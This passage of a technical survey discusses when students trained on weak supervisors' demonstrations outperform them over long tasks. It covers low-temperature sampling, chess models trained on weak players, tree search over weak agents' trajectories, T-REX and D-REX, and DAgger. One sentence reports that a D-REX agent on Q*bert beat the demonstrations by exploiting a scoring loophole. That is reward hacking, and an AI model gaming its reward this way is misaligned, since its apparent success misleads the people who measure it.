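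The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The supervisor, a language model with a billion parameters, answered about 60% of the problems correctly at an ordinary sampling temperature. At a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, its accuracy fell to zero. The accuracy of a smaller student trained on these answers with the log loss also stayed at zero. Both experiments are extreme cases of weak supervision, since their supervisors almost never produced an error-free run.

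## Random and systematic mistakes in chess

A student that has learned its supervisor's policy, including its mistakes, can avoid many of those mistakes by taking the most probable action in each state instead of sampling from the probabilities it learned. In chess, this has let models trained on weak players' games play whole games better than any of those players. The method reduces random mistakes but preserves systematic ones, and in a long task one systematic mistake can cancel the gain.

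### Two drivers on a long route

A hypothetical route has 50 junctions, each with one correct exit and two wrong ones, and any wrong turn ends the run in failure. A careless driver knows the route but takes a wrong exit at a tenth of the junctions, choosing either one equally often. A misinformed driver gets the first 49 junctions right but always takes the same wrong exit at the last.

Suppose a student learns each driver's probabilities exactly. A student of the careless driver gives the correct exit a probability of 0.9 at every junction. If it draws its actions from these probabilities, it completes 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of its runs, just as the driver does. If it always takes the most probable exit, it completes all of them. A student of the misinformed driver gives the wrong exit at the last junction a probability of 1, so it fails every run with either method. A test on single junctions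 would still pick the misinformed driver, the worse teacher, because it is right at 98% of junctions and the careless driver at only 90%.

Many real mistakes fall between these extremes. Suppose a driver goes wrong 60% of the time at one confusing junction, and a student trained on those runs always takes the most probable exit. If the driver's mistakes all lead to the same exit, the student will take that exit every time and never get through, even though the driver did in 40% of runs. If the mistakes split evenly between two wrong exits, each has a probability of 0.3 and the correct exit has 0.4, so the student is always right. Taking the most probable action therefore eliminates an intermittent mistake if the supervisor's most common choice in that state is correct, and makes the mistake constant otherwise.

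A constant mistake can occur in more places in a longer task. If a driver always makes a wrong turn at 1% of junctions, a student trained on recordings of that driver has a 37% chance of meeting none of those junctions on a route of 100, and more recordings of the same driver won't help. The damage is smaller if few routes pass through the bad junctions, or if a wrong turn only leads to a detour.

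Random slips can also be a problem if they end the run, because the later part of the task then goes unrecorded. Of 1,000 runs by the careless driver, about six would reach the 50th junction and probably none would reach the 100th. This is less of a problem in chess because the game usually continues after a bad move.

### Temperature as a majority vote

In language models, a setting called temperature, written τ, controls this choice. A model that has learned a probability p(a) for each action chooses actions with probabilities proportional to p(a)^(1/τ). At τ = 1 these are the learned probabilities. If three actions have learned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting τ to 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As τ approaches zero, the model always takes the most probable action.

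Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a low temperature lets a student beat the people it learned from. In their theory, a randomly chosen member of a group of demonstrators labels each input, and the student learns the average of their probabilities exactly. They prove four propositions:

- At τ = 1, the student can't beat its best demonstrator, because its expected reward is the average of all the demonstrators' rewards.
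- The student beats its best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if, and only if, it does so by always taking the most probable action.
- A low temperature is enough to beat a single demonstrator who acts correctly except for choosing uniformly at random some fixed share of the time.
- A low temperature is also enough to beat a group in which each member is perfect on a different part of the inputs and guesses on the rest, provided that the test covers at least two of those parts.

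The last case works even when most of the group is guessing. Suppose five chess players face a position with 20 legal moves, and only one of them knows the best move while the others guess at random. The best move then has a probability of 1/5 + (4/5 × 1/20) = 0.24, and every other move has 0.04 because the guesses are spread evenly. A low temperature acts as a vote among the players, so the best move can win even without a majority, as long as it has more votes than any other move.

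### Whole games by models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 50-million-parameter transformers on games played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given a board or the rules. The text included the game's result, but the training did not reward winning.

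The team then played each model against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, for 100 games per level, and calculated its rating. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

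A gain of 450 points is large enough that, under the usual rating formula, the stronger player should take about 93% of the points in a match. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reported a mean Lichess rating of 1525, with only 5% of people below 1000. A model trained only on very weak players' games therefore came close to average play.

To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000-capped model had played at low temperature. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at τ = 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. They concluded that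 most of the gain came from relatively large improvements in a small share of positions, which fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment.

This measurement resembles the advantage in the performance difference lemma, and it accounts for covariate shift because it uses positions from the student's own games. But the lemma requires the chance of winning if the τ = 1 model played the rest of the game. Stockfish's estimate may differ a lot from that, because a weak player can easily lose from a winning position.

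### Why the gain disappeared at 1500

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. A player rated 1000 may play like a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To check, they measured how varied the recorded moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

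That is a correlation across three overlapping datasets, and the measure covers mainly openings and endgames, where positions recur. It also can't distinguish varied good moves from varied bad ones. Another explanation is that a network of this size, playing without a board, can't get much beyond a rating of 1500 whatever it learns from. That would also explain why the other two models reached similar ratings from different data. The experiment lacks a strong ceiling, so PGR can't be calculated. Training the same network on games by much stronger players would provide that ceiling.

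A larger model shows a similar limit at a higher level. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained Allie, a transformer with 355 million parameters, on 91 million Lichess games labelled with the players' ratings, so that it could imitate a chosen level. In online games against people rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 when it imitated their level and drew its moves at τ = 1, and at 2260 when it always took the most probable move for a 2500-rated player. It reached 2528 only with added search, which looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move.

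Strong players calculate ahead too, and a network that picks a move in one pass probably can't reproduce all of that calculation. Sampling at a low temperature can remove a supervisor's random mistakes, but it can't supply skill that the student failed to learn.

### Mistakes that players share

Four years before these experiments, the McIlroy-Young team built Maia, a set of nine chess networks that each imitate players in a narrow rating band. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain that each network plays above the level of its training games. They compare the network trained on players rated 1100 to a committee of such players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes average out.

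The committee still makes the mistakes that its members share. In one position, the Maia networks predict that players choose a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as losing the queen for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Taking the most probable move would repeat the blunder in those cases and avoid it in the rest, though the move chosen instead might also be bad.

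McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as losing at least 10 percentage points of winning chances. It was right 71.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Blunders are therefore more common in certain positions and circumstances, but this doesn't make them systematic in the sense that matters here, because most players can still be right in those positions. For example, 15% of players might blunder in a difficult position while the rest find the best move.

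Whether a mistake looks random also depends on what information the student receives. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) compares two networks that differed mainly in whether they received the players' clock times as input. When people had almost run out of time, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions, with moves sampled at τ = 1, the network with the clock blundered on 11.4% and the one without it on 9.5%. The network without the clock could not distinguish hurried play from relaxed play, so it learned a blend of the two and played better than people when time was short and worse than them when time was plentiful.

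A more capable student may likewise detect patterns in its supervisor's mistakes that a simpler one would treat as noise, and reproduce those mistakes more faithfully. But knowing the cause of a mistake can also help prevent it. When Dziwniel and Lu gave the network the same positions with a false clock reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%.

### Positions with only one recorded move

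The propositions assume that the demonstrators' data cover every possible input. Chess breaks this assumption because, after about move 15, most games reach a position that appears nowhere else in the data. Such a position has only one recorded move, so any vote has to combine moves from similar positions, which the network must recognize as similar. Zhang and colleagues show that their model's internal representation groups positions partly by who is winning, and suggest that this is how it generalizes. The film-review theory of Lang and colleagues relied on the same kind of structure, with correct labels on neighboring inputs outweighing a wrong one.

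With too little data, a student may instead memorize each recorded move, including the mistakes. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this overfitting as a common weakness of behavior cloning on noisy demonstrations. The chess models were unusually well protected against it because the full Lichess dataset for those ten months contains about a billion games. Few agent tasks have a comparable amount of data.

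Chess also has regularities that hold far beyond the recorded games. In games made up of random legal moves, which look nothing like human play, Allie's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, and 96.6% of the time when its king was in check. Choosing a legal move is much easier than choosing a good one, but these figures suggest that a chess model's behavior doesn't immediately collapse in unfamiliar positions.

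### One supervisor instead of a crowd

Later work has examined parts of this explanation more on single questions than on whole tasks. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts who write about fictional facts. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20%, a language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

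Each simulated expert repeats the same false beliefs every time, so its errors are systematic, and errors are random only across the group. On average, 20 of the 100 experts answer a question correctly, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers. A student trained on just one expert would see no conflicting answers, so the false beliefs could not be outvoted and the student would learn them as facts.

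Abreu and colleagues also consider groups whose members share misconceptions, where a vote fails. A student can still beat every expert if the experts write mostly about what they know, because correct statements then outnumber false ones on each topic. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 10% of the facts. This doesn't help someone training a student on a single supervisor either, because there are no other experts to cover the topics that the supervisor gets wrong.

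One supervisor's random slips can still average out over repeated demonstrations, as the careless driver's do. If the supervisor is a language model, though, its developers can remove the slips by lowering the supervisor's own temperature, without training a student. A fair test would therefore compare the student with the supervisor running at its best temperature. Human supervisors have no temperature setting, so a student that averages out their slips offers something they couldn't easily get otherwise.

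### Low temperature over long sequences

Always taking the most probable action can also create systematic mistakes that the supervisor never made. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied language models that write long chains of reasoning and sometimes loop, repeating the same text endlessly. On competition mathematics at zero temperature, a student with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 30% of its answers, while the larger model that taught it looped in 4%.

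They reproduced the problem with a small maze in which five branches lead from a central point and only one reaches the goal. In one version, the demonstrator takes the correct branch 70% of the time and returns to the start 30% of the time. The student can't work out which branch is correct, so it spreads the 70% over all five, at 14% each. Returning to the start is then its most probable action, so at zero temperature it keeps going back. It solved about 5% of the mazes, while picking a branch at random would have solved 20%. The demonstrator's most common action was correct at every point, so a perfect student would have solved them all.

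In another version, the demonstrator tries branches at random until one reaches the goal. The student learns nearly equal probabilities for the branches, but small errors make it slightly prefer one or two, and the preference tends to persist on later visits. At zero temperature, the student often re-enters the same dead end, and it solved 44% of the mazes, compared with about 99% when it sampled its actions. The variation in the demonstrator's choices helped the student explore, and the low temperature removed that variation along with the noise. When Pipis and colleagues changed the demonstrations to favor untried branches, the student solved every maze at zero temperature.

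## Strong agents trained on the trajectories of weak agents

Lowering the temperature removes some of a supervisor's mistakes even if no one knows which actions were mistakes. If the environment scores each attempt, a student can also learn from the difference between its supervisor's good and bad attempts. Ye and colleagues used such scores in what is probably the most direct test so far of weak-to-strong training on agent tasks. Their students clearly outperformed the weak agents, but those agents supplied only the attempts, and the environment scored them correctly.

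### From weak attempts to training data

The team used three simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent searches an online store for a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary science experiments, and in ALFWorld, it does household tasks through text. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 1, but ALFWorld gives only a 0 or a 1.

In the main experiment, the supervisor was Llama 2 7B and the student was Llama 2 13B. The procedure had five steps:

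1. The researchers finetune the weak model on expert demonstrations.
2. The weak agent attempts each training task several times, with varied sampling settings so that the attempts differ.
3. The environment scores each attempt.
4. The researchers merge all attempts at a task into a tree. Two attempts share a branch as long as they take exactly the same actions after similar observations, and they split where their actions first differ.
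5. The strong student trains on the tree, either by preference training or by tree search.

The student learns by direct preference optimization (DPO) from pairs of continuations that start from the same split, one of which led to better scores. DPO raises the probability of the better continuation relative to the worse one, and a penalty keeps the student from moving too far from the weak model.

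Tree search uses a method known from game-playing programs, Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly walks from the start of the tree to one of its ends, and at each split it takes the branch with the highest value of

average score + γ√(ln N / n)

where n counts the visits to that branch, N counts visits overall, and γ sets how strongly the search favors branches it has seldom tried. After many walks, it extracts a single path by taking the branch with the highest average score at each split. The student then imitates that path by ordinary behavior cloning.

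Suppose an agent tries six times to find a mug. It goes to the kitchen four times and succeeds once, and it goes to the bedroom twice and succeeds both times. The kitchen branch has an average score of 0.25 and the bedroom branch has an average score of 1, so preference training would teach the student to favor the bedroom, and tree search would give it a bedroom path to imitate.

These averages estimate Q_t(s, a) from the performance difference lemma, so favoring the action with the higher average means favoring an action with a positive estimated advantage. The estimates are rough because few attempts pass through each split. They also undervalue any approach that the student could finish but the weak agent could not.

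### Results in three environments

The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100, on the test tasks.

| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (7B) | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Student (13B), preference training | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Student (13B), tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| 13B trained on expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| The same, plus preferences from its own attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
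| Expert-trained 13B, best of eight attempts | 52.3 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| Ceiling model (13B) | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The ceiling model starts as the expert-trained 13B model and then learns to prefer expert trajectories to its own. Measured against it, the tree-search student has a PGR of 0.88 on WebShop, 1.08 on ScienceWorld and 0.89 on ALFWorld. For preference training, the figures are 0.54, 0.90 and 0.79. (The paper's text puts the largest gain from preference training over the supervisor at 4.3%, but its table shows gains of 6 to 14 points.)

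Both kinds of student also beat the 13B model trained only on expert demonstrations. That comparison is uneven, because the students' training used outcome scores and the expert-trained model's did not.

The ALFWorld differences are small in absolute terms. Of the 134 test tasks, the supervisor solved 60, the expert-trained model 69, the tree-search student 77 and the ceiling 79. The percentages in the table all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that they come from single runs. Ye and colleagues also ran five random seeds and found the student's lead over the expert-trained model highly significant (p = 0.0001), but they don't name the environment.

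A more serious problem is that the student's starting point is unclear. The paper describes its training as "purely weak supervision" in one place, but elsewhere as an update that improves on the expert-trained model. If the student had already trained on expert demonstrations, some of its lead over the supervisor came from them rather than from the weak trajectories.

### The contribution of the outcome score

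Attempts share a branch only while their actions are identical, so every complete path in the tree is a sequence of actions that the weak agent carried out. Tree search is therefore close to choosing one promising attempt per task and cloning it. This selection can make a weak supervisor much better. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds in 45% of them would succeed at least once in six tries on 97% of tasks. Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which may be why choosing the best of eight attempts improved the expert-trained model by only one to four points. Still, the selected attempts should be much better than the supervisor's average attempt.

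The experiments don't isolate this effect because they include no student that imitates all the weak trajectories, good and bad. They also include no student that learns from a tree of the strong model's *own* attempts, so it is unclear whether the weak agent's exploration was useful, given that a correct score was available. The paper shows that a gain can survive in interactive tasks, but it doesn't show how the gain changes with the number of steps, because it gives no task lengths and doesn't break down its results by step count.

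Imitating all of a weak supervisor's runs could be much worse than imitating a selection of them, partly because failed runs tend to be longer and so supply more training examples. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash produced more training examples than the more successful Gemini 3 Pro (22,707 against 16,353) because its failed attempts took more steps. If half of a supervisor's runs fail and failed runs are twice as long as successful ones, two thirds of the examples for behavior cloning come from failures.

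Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, made the missing comparison for written mathematical reasoning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on smaller models' worked solutions, using all of them, only those with a correct final answer, or only those with an incorrect one. The table gives accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems. The model scored 60.2% before this training. When it was instead trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for correct answers), it scored 80.2%, which serves as the ceiling.

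| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student, all solutions | Student, correct only | Student, incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | not reported |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 70.2% |

With the smallest supervisor and no filtering, the student easily beat its supervisor and had a PGR of 0.41, but it did worse than before the training. The PGR can therefore be clearly positive even when training makes the student worse. Training only on correct solutions reversed the decline and raised the PGR to 0.77.

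The larger supervisor's incorrect solutions helped almost as much as its full set, so a wrong final answer doesn't make a trajectory useless. The student may have learned mainly to reason at length, which both supervisors had already learned through reinforcement learning on correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter supervisor without that training produced a worse student (67.2%) than the 1.5-billion-parameter one did. The benefit of incorrect solutions may not carry over to agents, because a later line of algebra can correct an earlier mistake, but an agent that deletes a file may be unable to recover it.

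Filtering the training trajectories made no difference in one study of coding agents. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) had a teacher model change some code and then try to reproduce the change from a written description, in runs of up to 115 steps. The study compared the lines of the two versions and never ran tests on the result. With training sets of up to 7,400 trajectories, students trained on trajectories with no required overlap did as well as those trained on complete matches.

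But the teacher here was the stronger model, as is usual. It solved 50.5% of the issues in a standard software-repair benchmark, while the student solved 24.4% before training, so even the teacher's unsuccessful runs probably contained many actions worth copying. The filter also measured whether the teacher's outputs were consistent with each other, not whether its code worked. Neither result shows what happens when a strong agent imitates all of a weak agent's trajectories in an interactive environment.

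### Random pairs, more attempts and weaker supervisors

To test the value of the tree, Ye and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B student on random pairs of complete trajectories, one with a better score than the other. On ALFWorld this student scored 60.4 (81 of 134 tasks), compared with 59.7 (80 tasks) for the expert-trained model, 61.9 (83) for pairs taken from the tree's splits and 65.7 (88) for tree search. The tree's pairs beat random ones by only two tasks, which is too few to show that the structure matters. The case for tree search is stronger, since it beat random pairs by seven tasks.

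The researchers also varied the number of attempts per tree from three to ten, and performance rose and then fell. On ScienceWorld, the tree-search student scored 57.6 with five attempts, 58.2 with six and 54.9 with seven. More attempts should make it easier to find a good path, so some of this drop may be noise. The main ScienceWorld result uses six attempts. With seven, the PGR would be 0.87 instead of 1.08. If they chose the number of attempts by looking at test scores, the main result is somewhat too favorable.

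In preference training on ScienceWorld, a larger penalty for departing from the weak supervisor (0.5 instead of 0.1) lowered the student's score from 54.9 to 49.2, below the expert-trained model's 53.6. This fits the theory of exact imitation, in which closeness to the supervisor limits the student's gain as well as its loss.

Trajectories from a more capable supervisor helped more. On WebShop, the expert-trained Llama 3 8B scored 60.8. Tree search raised its score to 63.7 using trajectories from Llama 2 7B, and to 65.3 using trajectories from the more capable Llama 2 13B. Even the weaker supervisor improved the score, though again the environment had scored its attempts.

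Once a correct score has removed failed trajectories, however, a supervisor's success rate can be a poor guide to how well it teaches. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared several teachers on computer terminal tasks, using 8,100 successful trajectories from each on the same set of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest teacher at solving tasks but produced the best students. Its students still did best after the researchers removed every trajectory with an error message, so demonstrations of error recovery don't explain their lead. The students were much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2, so the study compares strong teachers and doesn't test weak-to-strong training.

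### The theorem for preference training

Ye and colleagues also offer a theorem about preference training. It compares the student with π*, an unknown policy better than the expert-trained strong model. With N preference pairs, it says in effect that

J(student) ≥ J(π*) − C√((KL(π*, weak model) + ln(N/δ)) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant and KL measures how far π* is from the weak model. As N grows, the student approaches π* and so overtakes the expert-trained model.

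The theorem assumes that the student's model class contains such a policy, that this policy ranks every training pair correctly, and that the weak agent sometimes succeeds. These assumptions are fairly mild. The result depends mostly on a fourth assumption, that fitting the pairs better leads to a proportionally better score on the task. Covariate shift can make this false, because the pairs come only from states the weak agent reached. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound, but the constant C depends on how strongly fit and performance are connected, and C could grow with the length of the task.

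The theorem also doesn't match its proof. The proof produces a penalty proportional to the distance between π* and the weak model, and this penalty doesn't shrink as pairs accumulate. In the theorem, the distance appears only inside the term that does shrink. The objective as written pulls the expert-trained student toward the weak model, so uninformative pairs could make the student worse, although the paper argues that they would leave it unchanged. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

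### Text games in 2020

Students had outperformed their teachers on sequential tasks before researchers called this weak-to-strong generalization. In *Learning to Generalize for Sequential Decision Making*, Yin, Weischedel and May (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a small network to play text adventures about cooking, then trained larger students on 10 million recorded steps of its play. The best student, which used the pretrained language model BERT, earned 77% of the available points on unseen cooking games, compared with 70% for the teacher. On treasure hunts, a type of game neither had trained on, the student earned 57% and the teacher 33%. Games could last up to 100 steps.

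Unlike Ye and colleagues, the team didn't sort the recorded games by result. But the student learned the teacher's estimate of future reward for every available action, which contains much more information than the teacher's chosen action alone. A student of the same design reached 71% when it learned only which action the teacher preferred, which is closer to behavior cloning. The team also mixed different amounts of random play into the recordings, so the teacher's estimates covered many states it would not normally have reached.

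Much of the gain came from the student's pretraining. The same network without pretraining reached only 69%, and three other students that were not pretrained language models scored 65% to 67%. In one treasure hunt, the teacher kept locking and unlocking the same box, while the BERT student opened the containers in the right order. This supports the idea that pretraining can help a student in states where its supervisor's data are useless.

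Some of the success on treasure hunts did not depend on the student being stronger than the teacher. A student with the same architecture as the teacher scored 46%, also well above the teacher's 33%. Yin and colleagues found that this student was less confident in its choices and therefore explored more, which helped because a wrong move could not end these games. The reported 77% also somewhat overstates the strong student's advantage, because it is that student's best test score at any point in training.

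### Inferring the goal from ranked failures

Another approach is to work out what the supervisor was trying to achieve and then pursue that goal directly. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did this with a method called T-REX. It starts from a set of poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network learns to assign a reward to each state so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If R_i and R_j are the predicted totals for two demonstrations, the network's probability that j is the better one is

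e^(R_j) / (e^(R_i) + e^(R_j))

and training raises this probability for the pairs where j really ranks higher. A new agent then learns by trial and error to maximize the predicted reward. Suppose a robot's three demonstrations cover one, two and three meters. A clone would walk about as far as the demonstrations do, but a reward that increases with distance explains the ranking and also favors walking ten meters.

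T-REX learned from 12 demonstrations by partly trained agents on each of eight Atari games, and it beat the best demonstration on seven. On Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. An imitation method given the same demonstrations scored below their average on all eight games. But T-REX failed completely on Hero, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235.

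The rankings in these tests came from the true game scores, so T-REX, like the tree methods, relied on correct judgments of whole trajectories. But in a simulated hopping task, its performance held up until about 15% of the pairwise rankings were wrong. When paid crowd workers ranked the trajectories instead, with 63% to 88% accuracy depending on the game, T-REX still beat the demonstrator on five of the eight games.

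A follow-up method, D-REX, needs neither scores nor human rankings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, cloned the demonstrator and then made the clone act randomly more and more often. They assumed that noisier runs are worse, ranked the runs accordingly, and applied T-REX. The resulting agents beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. On Q*bert, the agent did so by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

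D-REX is the clearest evidence here that a student can beat a weak demonstrator over many steps without an outcome score. Its student practices in the environment, so it also trains on states that it reaches itself. Brown and colleagues prove that such a student will beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy by more than

d + 2e / (1 − γ)

where e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, d measures how far the student's behavior remains from that of the best policy, and γ discounts later rewards. The factor 1/(1 − γ) acts as a horizon. With e = 0.001, the second term is 0.2 for a horizon of 100 steps and 2 for a horizon of 1,000. If a task pays at most 1 in total, the guarantee is useless at the longer horizon, because no demonstrator can fall short by more than 1. If rewards accumulate at every step, the possible shortfall can grow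 with the horizon too, and long tasks need not be harder to satisfy.

Neither method is reliable for every set of demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a dataset for which every reward that best fits the T-REX objective leads to poor behavior, and the same example applies to D-REX. D-REX is particularly vulnerable to systematic mistakes because adding noise makes a demonstrator's habits rarer, good or bad. If the demonstrator always makes the same wrong turn, that turn will be most common in the runs with the least noise, which D-REX ranks highest, and the learned reward may favor it.

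## Correcting the student in the states it reaches

Behavior cloning gives a student no examples of how to recover from mistakes its supervisor never made. A direct remedy is to let the student act, then have the supervisor label the states it reached with the actions the supervisor would have taken. Unlike tree search or T-REX, this needs no score or ranking for whole trajectories, but the supervisor must be able to identify the right action in unfamiliar states. If it can, and the student's errors are recoverable, this method can remove most of the loss from compounding errors.

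### The DAgger algorithm

The standard method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It alternates between acting and retraining:

1. The supervisor performs the task, and the student trains on the recordings, as in behavior cloning.
2. The student attempts the task. The supervisor may take over some of the steps, acting with probability β at each one.
3. The supervisor labels every state these attempts reached with the action it would take there, whoever actually acted.
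4. The researchers add the new labels to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. They retrain the student on the whole collection and return to step 2.

After the last round, they keep the version of the student that does best in validation.

Suppose a student repairing software opens the wrong file on its third turn. The supervisor reads the history, including the mistake, and writes the command it would run next, perhaps a search for the function named in the bug report. The student trains to produce that command with the history as input, so it sees the mistake but isn't trained to repeat it.

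Letting the supervisor take some of the steps helps early on, when a poor student would otherwise fill the data with states that a better student will never visit. The supervisor's share of the steps must shrink so that its average over all rounds tends to zero. Otherwise the data would cover the states that the supervisor and student reach together, not those the student reaches alone. In the simplest version, the supervisor acts only in the first round.

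The old data stay in the collection because the states a student reaches change whenever the student does. A student trained only on the latest round could return to a mistake that an earlier round had corrected. The proof also relies on choosing the policy that does best on all rounds so far. Under suitable conditions on the training loss, which neural networks generally don't meet, the students' average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Each student's error is measured on the states that student reached, so at least one student must have a low error on its own states, which behavior cloning could not ensure.

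Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race on a track without barriers, a simple linear controller learned to steer from a human player. Behavior cloning didn't improve with more data, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the DAgger student never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the supervisor was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A clone that ended up right against an obstacle often got stuck there. DAgger students also got stuck at first, but they learned to jump free after the supervisor labelled those states.

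### How much correction can help

For a supervisor that picks one action in each state, Foster and colleagues give DAgger's guarantee, leaving out constant factors, as

J(supervisor) − J(student) ≲ μT ln|Π| / n

Here n is the number of rollouts the supervisor has labelled from start to finish, and |Π| is the number of policies in the student's class, which must include the supervisor's. The recoverability parameter μ (written u in the earlier bound) is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the supervisor takes over afterwards. The student can err at each of T steps, its error rate per step shrinks like ln|Π|/n, and each error adds at most μ to the loss. With a million policies, 1,000 labelled rollouts, T = 100 and μ = 1, the formula gives a loss of about 1.4 steps.

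In the two-condition model, the student that had a 1% chance of leaving the course at each step and never returned lost 37 steps in 100. In 100 of its rollouts, about 3,700 of the 10,000 states are therefore off course, and the supervisor labels each of these with the action that leads back. Suppose that, after retraining on these labels, the student errs on 1% of steps both on and off course. It then nearly always returns at once, and its loss falls from 37 steps to about 1. The earlier bound gives the same figure, because an error loses only one step if the supervisor then takes over, so uTε = 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1.

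If no action leads back to the course, as with the falling bicycle in the earlier example, those 3,700 labels do not help and the student still loses 37 steps.

### When recordings alone do as well

Even when errors are recoverable, interaction may add little. Behavior cloning with log loss and the same parameters at every step already has regret of order R ln|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward. If rewards accumulate at every step, R equals T, and DAgger's bound is better only if μ is well below 1. If the total reward is at most 1, DAgger's bound is better only if a wrong action reduces the reward by less than 1/T.

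Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general. Their counterexample has only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and μ is 1, yet every method loses on the order of T/n. For example, suppose one bug report in 1,000 requires a special routine at every step, and the student can't guess which of two routines the supervisor would use. Over 1,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that no such report arrives. This chance is the same whether the supervisor or the student is acting, because neither affects which reports come in.

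This result assumes that the student can represent the supervisor's policy. That was probably not true in the two video games, since a linear model can hardly reproduce a human player or a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, but for reasons that depend on the problem, and they construct examples that illustrate several of these reasons.

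In one example, the task has two steps. The supervisor's first action follows a complicated random pattern that takes many recordings to learn, while the right response at the second step is simple. A clone has to learn the pattern, but a DAgger student can get the first step wrong and learn to correct it at the second in only a few rollouts. In another example, a state that the supervisor never visits would reveal which policy the supervisor is following. A student that goes there on purpose learns the policy almost immediately, but DAgger does not look for such states. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are somewhat contrived.

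### Paying for labels one state at a time

The comparison changes if the supervisor doesn't have to label whole rollouts. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. In their version of DAgger, called Stagger, the student performs a rollout, the supervisor labels one state drawn at random from it, and the student updates before trying again. After N labels, the regret is at most about

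μT ln|Π| / N

This is the same formula as before, but with single labels in place of complete rollouts. In the earlier example, 1,000 labels would be enough, whereas DAgger used 100,000. Labelling a whole rollout is less efficient because the student can't use the first label to change its behavior before the supervisor provides the rest.

An interactive label usually costs more than one step of a recording, since someone has to study an unfamiliar situation. If it costs C times as much, the money for N labels would buy CN/T recorded trajectories. Comparing the two bounds, interaction is the better purchase when

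C < R / μ

For a task of 100 steps with a reward of up to 1 at each step, R is 100. If μ is 1, an interactive label could cost up to 100 times as much as a recorded step and still be worth buying. For bug repair, R is 1. If no wrong action lowers the chance of success by more than 0.05, an interactive label could be worth up to 20 times the price of a recorded step. If one wrong action can ruin the repair, μ is 1 and the bounds don't justify paying extra. These calculations leave out the cost of running the student, which isn't negligible for an agent that has to run large test suites.

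Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robots, in runs of 1,000 steps. On several of them, it matched or beat behavior cloning with half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

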